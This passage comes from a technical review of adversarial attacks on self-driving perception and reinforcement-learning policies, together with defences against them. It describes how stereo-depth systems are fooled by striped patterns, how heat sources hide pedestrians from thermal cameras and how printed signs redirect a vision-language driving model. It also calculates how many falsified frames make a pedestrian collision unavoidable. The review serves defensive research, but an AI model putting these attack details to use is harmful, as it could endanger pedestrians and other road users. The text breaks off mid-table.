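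| Position of the pattern | With access to the network | With queries only |
|---|---|---|
| In front | 55% | 50% |
| Left | 33% | 29% |
| Right | 37% | 31% |
| Above | 42% | 33% |
| Below | 48% | 38% |

Access to the network made surprisingly little difference, at most ten percentage points. Mounting the pattern off-centre mattered more, even though the researchers had designed it to tolerate such errors. The results table doesn't include an ordinary printed picture, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the computed pattern and how much from having any unfamiliar object in front of the camera. The rates also describe single decisions, so a pattern that succeeds at half of all viewing angles might cause a crash if those angles follow one another, but at worst a zigzag otherwise.

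Pan and colleagues also tested attacks that change the environment's dynamics, such as the friction of the road. They consider these more realistic than false observations because they require no access to the policy's software. A printed pattern requires no such access either, so their argument applies mainly to attacks on data inside the vehicle.

Duckietown, an open platform for teaching and research with small self-driving robots, presents a study that Hosseini and Qadir ran entirely in the platform's simulator. The study is therefore not a second physical test. Hosseini and Qadir poisoned the training of a PPO agent by altering its images and rewards, without using any object. With altered images, the agent ended up driving in circles, and with altered rewards it drove in the wrong direction along the road. They name real-world tests as future work.

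The victims and settings compare as follows.

| Study | How the victim had learned | What the attacker changed | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boloor and colleagues | Reinforcement learning (A3C) and imitation; detailed figures only for imitation | Black lines on the road | Simulation |
| Yang and colleagues | Imitation | Coloured rectangles on the road | Simulation |
| Buddareddygari and colleagues | Reinforcement learning (actor-critic) | A patterned object beside the track | Simulation |
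| Pan and colleagues | Reinforcement learning (DQN) | A printed pattern | Real toy robot |
| Hosseini and Qadir | Reinforcement learning (PPO) | Images and rewards during training | Simulation |

Only one test here combines a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a real object, and it used a toy robot that moves around a playground. All of these attackers changed where the victim steered, and none tried to stop an agent from braking for a pedestrian. A pattern that the network treats as a kerb would not obviously help an attacker make it miss a person.

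### Striped patterns and stereo depth

Recent work on sensors and perception software comes closer to real cars, and some of it concerns pedestrians directly. This work covers the software that would give a policy its list of objects and distances, however the policy was trained, so it is not specific to reinforcement learning.

Many vehicles and robots estimate distance with two cameras mounted side by side. The software looks for the same point in both images and measures how far it shifts between them. If the cameras are a distance b apart and have a focal length of f pixels, a point that shifts by d pixels is f·b/d away. With cameras 0.3 metres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 7 metres away shifts by about 43 pixels.

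The method depends on finding the right match, and a regular pattern contains several close matches. Suppose the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels in the image. Shifts of 53 and 33 pixels then fit almost as well as the true shift of 43. The software would place the object at 5.7 metres if it chose 53 and at 9.1 metres if it chose 33. Stripes may also work better than a computed picture when the car is approaching. The stripes widen in the image in the same proportion as the shift grows, so a mismatch by one stripe produces the same percentage error at every distance.

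The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests of this weakness by Sara Rampazzi's group and two Japanese universities. The researchers found it in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In a driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the car behind then underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Rampazzi notes that ordinary objects, such as a fence with regular bars, can cause the same error without an attacker.

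Braking for no reason is dangerous when another car is close behind, but it is the opposite of what the attacker at the crosswalk wants. The announcement says that a pattern can also make an obstacle appear further away, which would be more useful to that attacker. It gives no success rates for either effect. The paper is due at a computer security conference in November 2026.

Other research suggests that only some striped patterns work. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports a test in which a patch with a simply repeated pattern had almost no effect, and the software estimated 7.1 metres for an object at 7 metres. Repeated textures had worked when researchers added them digitally across a whole image, but a small physical patch seems to leave the software enough correct matches around it. A different arrangement of the same kind of texture worked much better. These results don't contradict the Florida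 group's claim that a small pattern is enough if it is in the right place, but they do mean that success with one pattern and one depth algorithm is weak evidence about other patterns or algorithms.

Measuring such errors on a moving vehicle is also awkward. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) drove a robotic ground vehicle towards two patches, from 10 metres away to 2 metres, and recorded about 144 pairs of images per run. The study had no lidar to measure the true distances, so its reference values were also estimated from the images.

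### Heat and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras detect pedestrians by their body heat and are most useful at night and in fog, when ordinary cameras work poorly. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined three thermal cameras and found weaknesses in how the cameras turn heat into an image.

The most relevant weakness for the crosswalk arises when the camera compresses its measurements. The sensor distinguishes at least 16,000 levels of heat, but the detection software usually works with 256. The camera normally divides these 256 levels unevenly across the temperature range so that faint but important differences remain visible. In a scene with many different temperatures, however, it can fall back on dividing them evenly. If the scene then spans 30 degrees, a pedestrian who is 5 degrees warmer than the background differs from it by about 42 levels. If a hot object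 widens the span to 180 degrees, the difference shrinks to about 7 levels, and the pedestrian almost merges into the background.

A single heat source changes the brightness of the whole image, whereas an object in the scene normally affects only the pixels that show it. The change extends to the part of the image with the pedestrian, so the attacker never has to touch or cover her. The source can be invisible to passers-by and to the people in the car. The attacker needs some knowledge of how the camera processes images, which manuals and data sheets often provide, but doesn't need the car's software or a computed pattern.

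Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested this weakness on three object detectors and two models that combine thermal and ordinary images. It reduced a standard score for pedestrian detection by up to 50%, and the score of the combined models by 45%. Adding an ordinary camera did not remove the problem, at least in these models. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the detectors missed pedestrians in up to 100% of cases.

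The other weaknesses can make the camera show obstacles that do not exist. Thermal cameras recalibrate themselves every few minutes, and a heat source in view during recalibration can leave a false shape in the image. The shape may appear only after the source has gone, and it may last for minutes. Reflections inside the lens can also produce false shapes. In the driving tests, attempts to create false obstacles had a success rate of up to 91%.

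For a policy that receives a list of objects, a missed pedestrian is the false observation an attacker wants. The experiments did not connect the detectors to such a policy, but they are some of the strongest evidence here that someone outside a moving vehicle can make the software miss a real pedestrian.

### Printed text and vision-language models

Some experimental vehicles and drones use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Such a model might describe the road ahead and then send the car's controls a decision to stop. Because the model can process text in images, an attacker can try to give it instructions on a sign.

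*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studies this attack, and one of its examples nearly matches the crosswalk in this report's running example. The researchers showed DriveLM, a driving system that here used GPT-4o, a scene with people crossing the street and a sign reading "Proceed". It correctly decided to stop. When they changed only the sign's colours, it decided to proceed.

CHAI therefore searches for the wording and appearance of the sign, including its colours, size and placement. It looks for one sign that works across many images of a scene, since the attacker cannot know exactly what the camera will record. The attacker can query the model and knows its general instructions, but has no access to its weights and cannot touch the vehicle or its data.

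In simulation, the sign produced the output the attacker wanted in up to 81.8% of tests with DriveLM, 72.8% of tests where a drone had to choose a place for an emergency landing, and 95.5% of tests where a drone had to track an object. On a real robotic vehicle, under varying light and viewing conditions, the success rate reached at least 87%. The attack targets the model's decisions, so these figures are not crash rates.

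The rate on the real vehicle is well above the 55% that Pan and colleagues achieved with their best-placed pattern. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap may be due to the fact that a computed pattern depends on details that distance, printing and poor light destroy, whereas lettering is meant to stay legible in those conditions. However, anyone nearby can also read the sign. Burbano and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a removable display and delete the message afterwards.

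A policy trained by reinforcement learning on positions and speeds doesn't take text as input, so the word "Proceed" on a sign can't affect it directly. But if a vision-language model determines whether the crosswalk is clear and passes the result to the policy, a sign that misleads the model also gives the policy a false observation.

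## From a wrong action to a crash

Laboratory attacks on trained policies show a danger on the road only if a longer argument holds. It has five premises:

1. A bounded change to the observation can make the policy choose a wrong action.
2. An attacker can deliver that change to a vehicle.
3. The error passes through the rest of the vehicle's software and changes how the vehicle moves.
4. Harm follows before a person or another system intervenes.
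5. Policies of this kind control real vehicles.

Simulations support the first premise well, and the evidence for the second depends on how the attacker reaches the sensors. The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold for the same vehicle. Researchers have tested them on different vehicles, so multiplying the published success rates does not give the probability of a crash.

### How a vehicle absorbs brief errors

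A policy that reads a list of objects usually gets the list from a *tracker*. The detection software processes each camera image separately, and the tracker links its results over time. A common type, the Kalman filter, predicts where each object should be in the next image and corrects the prediction when the detector finds the object again. The tracker adds an object to the list only after several consecutive detections and deletes it only after several consecutive misses.

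Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) compare three object-tracking settings in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* Apollo, an open driving system from Baidu, adds an object after four detections and deletes it after six misses. Autoware.AI, another open system, uses three detections and five misses, and one research tracker uses four and forty.

Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian from the detector in 60% of images, independently each time. The chance that the detector misses her in the next six images is 4.7%. If the attack hides her in 90% of images, that chance rises to 53%, but the chance of forty misses in a row is only 1.5%. An attack can therefore fool the detector most of the time without making the tracker delete her. Once the tracker has deleted her, though, requiring several detections in a row helps the attacker. If the detector finds her in only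 10% of images, the chance that it finds her in any given four consecutive images, which would put her back on the tracker's list, is one in 10,000.

Planning and control also reduce the effect of errors. A planner chooses a path and speed for the next few seconds and replaces the plan many times a second, so a single bad plan does not last. If a car that should be braking at 6 metres per second squared stops braking for a tenth of a second, it ends up about 2 km/h too fast. Some vehicles also limit the commands they will carry out. For example, the driver-assistance system OpenPilot blocks accelerations above 2 metres per second squared and decelerations above 3.5. These limits block extreme commands, but they do not make the car brake when the planner fails to tell it to.

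All of this filters out errors that are brief or random, but a small error that always points the same way can get through. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) shows this for cars that share their sensor data. In the CARLA simulator, one car sent another falsified data that shifted the apparent position of a stopped vehicle by at most half a metre, so that it no longer seemed to block the lane. The receiving car ran detection, tracking, prediction and cruise control in a closed loop. In four of ten runs it braked late, with less than 1.5 seconds to collision instead of 2.6. In the worst run it was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact. Ten runs is a small sample, but the case resembles that of the pedestrian who has just left the kerb, where half a metre also determines whether the road is clear.

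A policy without a separate tracker, as in some end-to-end designs, has only its own memory to fall back on. The braking agent of Chae and colleagues has half a second of memory.

### Hidden stop signs and hidden pedestrians

Most research on hiding objects from a detector reports *component-level* success, the share of images in which the detector misses the object. Wang and colleagues asked whether these misses lead to a *system-level* effect, such as a car running a stop sign.

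In one study, researchers reproduced or obtained printed stop signs from three earlier attacks, filmed them from distances between 45 and 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors found them. In a driving simulator, they then dropped detections to match those rates and passed the rest to a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers. None of the attacks made the car run the stop sign in ten trials at each speed, from 25 to 35 miles per hour, although their success rates against the detectors alone were as high as 71.2%.

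The 71.2% success rate overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and beyond 20 metres the detector could not find an ordinary stop sign either. Scored the same way, the ordinary sign has a success rate of 66.4%. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

Distance also explains the other failures. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop, so the attack must keep the sign hidden until the car is closer than that. One attack left the sign visible in 90.4% of images taken from 15 to 20 metres away.

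Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the whole vehicle, with two changes:

- **Sign sizes.** Earlier attackers optimised their patterns for all image sizes of the sign equally. A distant sign grows slowly as the car approaches, so the camera records far more images in which it is small. The number of images at size s falls in proportion to 1/s², and the new attack weights the sizes accordingly.
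- **Distances.** The new attack covers only the range from the point where the detector first finds the sign to the last point where the car can still stop.

The redesigned signs caused violations in about 70% of runs on average, ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the detector and speed. Neither change alone had this effect.

The finding that earlier attacks had no effect also depends on the settings. At 35 miles per hour, with the car braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, one of the original attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. It caused none when the car braked at 6.0 metres per second squared.

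It does not hold for pedestrians at all. An earlier attack, a printed T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from detectors, led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs without any redesign. At 35 miles per hour, the rate was 60% to 100%, depending on the detector. The redesigned pattern raised the average to 82%. Wang and colleagues added these patterns to real video digitally instead of printing them, so the results are weaker evidence on the second premise than the stop-sign tests. The results are the closest match to the crosswalk for the third premise.

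A test's result depends as much on whether the car can react as on what is measured. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), one kind of extra training data gave a planner its lowest collision rate on replayed dangerous scenes. But in a closed-loop test, where the car can react, the same planner collided in 38.8% of runs, up from 37.5% before the extra training. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports a similar gap between measures. On one recorded drive, a random texture counted as a 100% successful attack on one planner, yet the planner's collision rate did not change. Across many recorded drives, however, a computed patch raised from 4.9% to 22.8% the share of cases in which another planner came too close in time to a collision.

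### Tests on commercial cars

The same research group then tested four commercial cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) attached patterns from three published attacks to stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour signs. They had computed the patterns on two publicly available detectors. In 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, the car displayed the sign correctly every time. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar recognition models.

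The other two combinations, both against the stop-sign display of the same car, worked in all three runs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported consistent success against a commercial system, which it described as the first such demonstration. So these attacks can work on a production car, but success on one model is weak evidence that they will work on another.

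Part of the reason may be that some cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for as little as one second, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each, the sign stays hidden 35% of the time. Making the car detect a sign that does not exist takes only one success, so even a 10% chance at each of ten moments works 65% of the time.

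Memory cannot be the whole explanation, however. All six attacks failed on the one car that did not keep the sign in memory, and the car on which two attacks succeeded did keep it. Most of the patterns probably failed because they did not transfer to the cars' networks.

These tests also took place at 5 miles per hour, with three runs per combination, and success was judged by the dashboard display rather than by how the car drove. This kind of memory would not protect the pedestrian either, because someone the car detected a minute ago may no longer be on the crosswalk, whereas a stop sign stays where it is.

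Tests with moving hardware exist only at a much smaller scale. For *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked small research vehicles that follow a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. The network had learned to steer from labelled images, not by reinforcement learning, and the attacker was already inside the vehicle's software. In each run, the vehicle drove normally for five seconds and was then attacked for eight.

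An iterative gradient attack shifted the steering command by 0.42 on average, and lane markings projected onto the floor shifted it by 0.27. Overwriting the network's output shifted it by 0.72, which supports the earlier point that an attacker with this much access may not need false observations. The gradient attack had a generous budget of roughly 57 grey levels per pixel. It also used so much of the onboard computer that the frame rate fell by 68.5%, which a monitoring program could notice. Nguyen and colleagues measured changes in steering, not crashes, so their results show that an altered image affects the steering but not that it leads to harm.

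### How many false frames make a collision unavoidable

The fourth premise depends first on time. Suppose the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van when the car is D metres away. To stop 3 metres short of her, the car needs

3 + v·t + v²/(2a) metres,

where v is its speed, t the delay between a true observation and full braking, and a the deceleration. Each false frame uses up v·Δt metres, where Δt is the time between frames. The smallest number of consecutive false frames that makes the collision unavoidable is therefore (D − distance needed)/(v·Δt), rounded down, plus one.

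At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 3 + 4.2 + 16.1 = 23.2 metres. If D is 40 metres, that leaves 16.8 metres. At ten frames per second the car travels 1.39 metres during each false frame, so it can still stop in time after twelve false frames but not thirteen. The table shows how many false frames the car can tolerate at other speeds and braking rates. The weakest braking rate is the gentler of the two in Wang and colleagues' 2023 simulations, and the strongest is the one available to Chae and colleagues' braking agent.

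| Speed | Braking at 9.8 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² | 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 38 | 35 | 30 |
| 50 km/h | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| 60 km/h | 11 | 6 | 0 |

In the last case, the car cannot stop in time even if every observation is true. The earlier example, in which six false frames were enough, started at 21 metres and assumed full braking at 9.8 m/s² with no delay. With the delay and weaker braking used here, the car cannot stop within 21 metres, so the attacker would have had to start sooner.

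A camera that records twenty images per second doubles the number of frames on which the attack must work but barely changes the time it must last, about 1.3 seconds at 50 km/h. Time and distance are therefore better measures than the number of frames of what the attacker has to achieve. A pattern that works on a random half of the frames works on thirteen in a row about once in 8,000 tries. A pattern that works on every frame between 40 and 23 metres would be enough, even if it failed at every other distance.

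A tracker can raise or lower the number of false frames an attack needs. If the tracker requires four detections before it adds the pedestrian, the car loses three more frames after the attack ends, so ten false frames are enough instead of thirteen. If the tracker was already following her and deletes objects only after forty missed detections, hiding her from 40 metres onwards has no effect, because the car would reach the crosswalk in 29 frames.

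### Collision rates without a defence

Two studies measured how often undefended reinforcement learning agents crash under attack while making an unprotected left turn across traffic in the simulator SUMO. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the attacker could alter every observation. In a January 2026 study by Wei and colleagues, the attacker could alter observations at no more than five steps per episode. SAC and TD3, like PPO, are standard algorithms for training agents with continuous actions. Each cell gives the collision rate, with the rate of successful turns in brackets.

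| Study and agent | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, PPO | 0% (100%) | 59% (41%) | 97% (4%) | 99% (1%) | – |
| Fan and colleagues, SAC | 0% (100%) | 1% (99%) | 65% (35%) | 94% (7%) | – |
| Fan and colleagues, TD3 | 22% (74%) | 34% (57%) | 45% (3%) | 77% (5%) | – |
| Wei and colleagues, PPO | 0% (100%) | – | 82% (18%) | 87% (13%) | 90% (10%) |
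| Wei and colleagues, SAC | 11% (89%) | – | 57% (43%) | 87% (13%) | 91% (9%) |
| Wei and colleagues, TD3 | 13% (87%) | – | 58% (42%) | 83% (18%) | 90% (11%) |

Attacking five well-timed steps did nearly as much damage as attacking every step. At the smallest budget, attacks hardly affected SAC, while PPO's collision rate averaged 59%, with a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points. In the first study, two agents trained with safety constraints, but not against attacks, never crashed without an attack but crashed in 92% and 93% of episodes at a budget of 0.05.

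Both studies add defences that lower these rates considerably. The undefended results are strong evidence for the first premise, and they show that the wrong actions can be dangerous, not just inefficient. They offer little support for the third premise, because the attacker writes directly into the agent's list of distances and speeds, and the agent's chosen acceleration goes straight to the simulated car. There is no tracker to smooth the false values, no second sensor to check them against and no emergency brake to override the result.

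### Why lost reward is a poor measure of danger

Many of the attack results in earlier sections are measured as lost reward. In a driving task, the reward combines safety with speed or comfort, and these can move in opposite directions. Fan and colleagues reward the agent with v/15 at each step, where v is its speed in metres per second, and subtract 1 for a collision. At 13 metres per second the agent earns 0.87 per step, so the collision penalty cancels the reward from little more than one step of driving. The agent loses more only if the crash also ends the episode, which stops it from earning further reward.

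As PPO's collision rate rose from 0% to 99%, its average speed rose from 13.05 to 13.67 metres per second, which increased the speed part of its reward. At a budget of 0.03, TD3 slowed to 8.2 metres per second. It completed only 3% of its turns but crashed in 45% of episodes, less than half as often as PPO. In about half of the episodes, it neither arrived nor crashed. TD3 looks more badly affected when judged by speed or completed turns, but PPO was the greater danger to other road users.

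An attacker can make an agent behave unsafely without lowering its reward. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied agents that must earn reward while obeying safety constraints. One of their most effective attacks chose false observations that raised the agent's reward. The agent broke its safety constraints, but anyone monitoring only its reward would have seen nothing wrong. For a car rewarded for speed, such an attack would make the road look clearer than it is. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) builds on earlier findings that safety violations can occur without a drop in reward.

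Aggregate driving scores, like rewards, can fail to distinguish a crash from a safe stop. *AD²* (2026) uses a common score that multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes its route scores 50, the same as one that stops safely halfway. Collision rates, speeds at impact and minimum times to collision are more informative than the score or the reward.

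### Who or what could intervene

A driver or an emergency brake may still stop a car that is heading for a crash. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, using OpenPilot in a driving simulator. The car approached a slower vehicle at 50 miles per hour. Drawing on earlier measurements of what patches can do, the researchers altered the software's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead by 10 to 38 metres, rather than computing actual patches.

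Without any intervention, all 120 runs with a falsified distance ended in an accident. Not every one was due to the attack, since OpenPilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs with true data, most of them when the vehicle ahead suddenly braked to a stop. The share of accidents that each safeguard prevented was:

| Safeguard | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Emergency braking with an independent sensor | 100% |
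| Emergency braking with the falsified distance | 19% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% |
| Driver who reacts after 1 second | 53% |

The independent brake succeeded partly because it brakes hard early, as soon as the time to collision falls below the car's speed in metres per second divided by 3.8. At 50 km/h, it would start braking 3.7 seconds, or about 51 metres, before reaching a pedestrian in the car's path. A driver who first notices the danger at 40 metres and takes 2.5 seconds to react travels almost 35 metres before touching the brake.

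Unlike the policy, an attentive driver still sees the road as it is, because the attack does not change the view through the windscreen. But it is hard for the driver to notice in time that the car is not going to brake. A driverless taxi has no driver to step in and depends entirely on its other systems.

The most serious objection to the step from a wrong action to a crash is probably that a separate safety system could prevent the crash. If the emergency brake uses its own sensor and that sensor detects the pedestrian, the attacker has to deceive it as well. This objection fails when the brake relies on the same falsified data, and it is weaker for steering. When Chen and colleagues falsified the curve that the car was meant to follow, independent emergency braking prevented only 41% of accidents, and a driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds prevented 48%.

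### Which policies control real vehicles

The fifth premise is the hardest to check because "a policy trained by reinforcement learning" can mean several things. Developers have described at least three uses.

The first deep reinforcement learning agents for driving controlled the car directly. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), a research demonstration by the British company Wayve, a real car learned to follow a lane on a private road from its camera images. Its reward was the distance it covered before the safety driver took over.

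Training in simulation is a second use. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, published *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) with academic colleagues. They trained a policy by combining imitation of recorded human driving with reinforcement learning, and it failed less often in difficult simulated situations than a policy trained only by imitation. The paper does not establish that Waymo's taxis use this policy.

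The third use is fine-tuning. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip maker Nvidia, describes a large model that first learns from examples and then improves through reinforcement learning. It outputs a planned path and written reasoning, and Nvidia reports road tests. Such a model is very different from the small agents in the two left-turn studies, which turn 26 numbers into an acceleration.

The wide use of learned driving software does not by itself show that reinforcement learning agents are driving cars. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenPilot has more than 10,000 users, who have driven over 100 million miles with it, and its networks predict the car's path directly from camera images. But *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), from OpenPilot's developer comma.ai, describes a policy that learns from human driving data inside a simulator, which is closer to imitation than to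 learning from rewards.

For most commercial vehicles, outsiders do not know which parts of the final policy reinforcement learning shaped, what the reward was, or how often other software overrides the policy's choice. Wang and colleagues faced the same problem with sign recognition, a much simpler function. The commercial systems were closed, so the researchers could test them only from outside.

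These publications do not show that the kind of agent that crashed in 99% of simulated turns drives cars on public roads, so the premise has little public support in its narrow form. The broader premise, that neural networks help to drive real vehicles, is true. Those networks may be vulnerable however they were trained, since the painted lines of Boloor and colleagues also misled a driving agent trained by imitation. But the collision rates of the small simulated agents do not carry over to the networks in real vehicles.

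No investigator has publicly traced a road accident to an attack on the observations of any driving policy, trained by reinforcement learning or not. The known successful attacks on real cars were tests by researchers. The lack of known cases suggests that such attacks are rare, but it is weaker evidence that they are impossible, because some would be hard to recognise afterwards. A projected pattern disappears when the attacker switches off the projector, and an image altered inside the car's software leaves no trace on the road. Unless the car stored both the camera's recording and the network's input, an investigator could easily mistake either attack for an ordinary failure to detect a pedestrian.

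## Training and certifying policies that withstand false observations

The undefended agents in the left-turn simulations crashed in up to 99% of attacked episodes. Researchers have tried to make such agents harder to mislead, either by changing how they learn or by calculating limits on what an attacker can achieve. "Robust" has at least three meanings in this work:

- A policy's *actions* are robust if no permitted report changes them by more than a small amount.
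- Its *return* is robust if it stays high under the strongest permitted attacker.
- Its *safety* is robust if collisions stay rare under that attacker.

A policy can have robust actions, safety or a high return without having the other two. A car that never brakes has robust actions, because no observation changes them, but it hits the pedestrian. A car that stops at every crosswalk, occupied or not, is safe there but earns a poor return. A cautious car may switch between medium and strong braking as the attacker alters its observations and still stop in time, so it is safe but its actions are not robust. Under the reward that Fan and colleagues use, the penalty for a collision is only slightly larger than the reward for one step of driving, so a car that crashes at the end of its turn keeps most of its return.

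### Why adding attacked observations to training often fails

Adversarial training, a standard defence for image classifiers, trains the network on attacked images with the correct labels. The obvious equivalent for an agent is to attack its observations while it learns. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tried this with PPO on simulated robots, attacking either half or all of the training steps. In tests without an attacker, the one-legged Hopper, which normally scored 3,168 points, scored 174 after training with half the steps attacked and 6 with all of them attacked. A DQN agent trained with half its frames attacked scored 10 points instead of 21 at Pong without an attacker, and still lost every point under attack.

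Attacks during training can prevent an agent from learning because, unlike a classifier with a fixed set of training images, it learns from the situations its own actions lead to. If attacks make an untrained walking agent fall immediately, it never practises walking. A braking agent that crashes whatever it does gets no information about which action was better. Attacks can also make observations ambiguous. If "pedestrian on the pavement" is sometimes true and sometimes false, an agent without memory has to respond the same way in both cases.

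The setup of that experiment may partly explain the collapse. When Zhang and colleagues repeated this kind of training in 2021, the Hopper agent earned a respectable 2,755 points without an attacker. But under the strongest of six attacks it earned 291, less than half the 636 points earned by an agent with ordinary training. They attribute such results to the weak gradient attacks used in training, which don't prepare an agent for stronger ones.

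### Penalising changes in the action

The 2020 paper instead leaves the agent's experience unattacked and adds a penalty to the training objective. The justification is the bound described earlier, which links the loss of return to the largest shift in action probabilities. For a single continuous brake, the method, SA-PPO, adds

(κ/2) Σ max [μ(ŝ) − μ(s)]² / σ²

to the quantity that PPO minimises. The sum runs over the states the agent visited, the maximum is over the permitted reports ŝ, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. The maximal action difference attack searches for the same maximum, so the agent in effect learns to leave that attack nothing to find.

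SA-DQN, the version for Q-values, penalises any report that brings another action close to the preferred one, a\*:

Σ max { max [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c }

The inner maximum is taken over all permitted reports and all actions other than a\*. If not braking has a value of −3 and strong braking a value of −5 under some report, the penalty is 2. Once the value of strong braking exceeds that of every other action by at least the small margin c for every permitted report, the penalty no longer affects training.

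Finding the most damaging false observation exactly is too hard for a large network, so the researchers used two approximations. One is a gradient search, which may miss the worst case. The other, *convex relaxation*, replaces the network with a simpler function guaranteed to bound its output, so it may overstate the danger but never understates it.

SA-PPO's benefit varied greatly between simulated robots. The humanoid's score under the strongest attack tested rose from 884 to 6,074, while Hopper's rose only from 733 to 1,403. The humanoid also improved without an attacker, from 5,271 to 6,624. But the penalty can make an agent sluggish, because it penalizes every change of action equally, including changes the agent needs to make. In the 2021 tests, SA-PPO roughly halved HalfCheetah's score without an attacker, from 7,117 to 3,632.

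### Training against an attacker that learns

*Alternating training with learned adversaries* (ATLA), the method of the 2021 paper, returns to attacked experience but uses a better attacker. It seeks the policy π whose return is highest when the attacker ν does its worst:

max over π of min over ν of the expected return.

The agent and the attacker are both neural networks. Training alternates between them, starting with the agent, and updates one while the other stays fixed. This probably avoids some of the trouble with the simpler approach because the attacker also starts untrained, so the untrained agent faces something closer to random noise.

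The researchers also gave some agents a memory, in the form of an LSTM network, because past observations can help reveal the true state. The table shows average rewards without an attack and, after the slash, under the strongest of six attacks. For each method, the researchers trained 21 agents per robot and reported the one with median robustness.

| Training | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
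|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

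The combination in the last row did best under attack on every robot. According to Zhang and colleagues, the penalty makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input, while the learned attacker exposes poor decisions that such a network would still make. Memory did not help by itself. An Ant with memory but ordinary training still scored −513 under attack.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

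Training a second network costs time and extra experience. WocaR, introduced in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), estimates the damage directly. It learns a second set of Q-values, W, from the rule

W(s, a) = r + γ · min W(s′, a′),

where the minimum covers every action a′ that some permitted report could make the policy take in the next state. The agent learns to raise both its ordinary value and this worst-case value.

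In the crosswalk example, if permitted reports can change strong braking to medium braking but never to no braking, the worst case excludes the collision and W remains close to the ordinary Q-value. If one report can prevent braking, W falls sharply, even at earlier steps, which gives the agent a reason to slow down sooner. WocaR also concentrates its penalty on states where the choice of action matters most. With the invented Q-values used earlier, almost all of the penalty would apply at the crosswalk rather than on the empty road.

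### Training on bounds of the network's output

RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, likewise distinguishes harmless changes from dangerous ones. Its loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss and an adversarial one:

L = κ · L_ordinary + (1 − κ) · L_adversarial

To compute the second part for a DQN, the program calculates the lowest and highest Q-value that each action could receive from any permitted report. It then compares the action taken, a, with every alternative y:

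L_adversarial = Σ D(y) · max(0, highest Q(y) − lowest Q(a) + D(y)/2)

D(y) is how much worse y is than a for the true observation, or zero if it is no worse. The second factor measures how far the two ranges overlap, including a safety margin of half D(y).

Suppose that reports could move each Q-value at the crosswalk by up to 20 points either way. Strong braking (−4) could fall to −24, and medium braking (−9) could rise to 11. With the margin of 2.5, the overlap is 37.5, and multiplying it by the original Q-value difference of 5 gives a loss of about 188. No braking (−60) could rise only to −40. With a margin of 28, its overlap with strong braking is 12, but the Q-value difference of 56 makes the loss 672. Training therefore gives more weight to separating strong braking from no braking than from medium braking.

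The next table shows scores in the Atari game Road Runner for agents trained with a budget of 1/255, one grey level per pixel. The last column is an estimate of the worst case, explained below.

| Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | Estimated worst case at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
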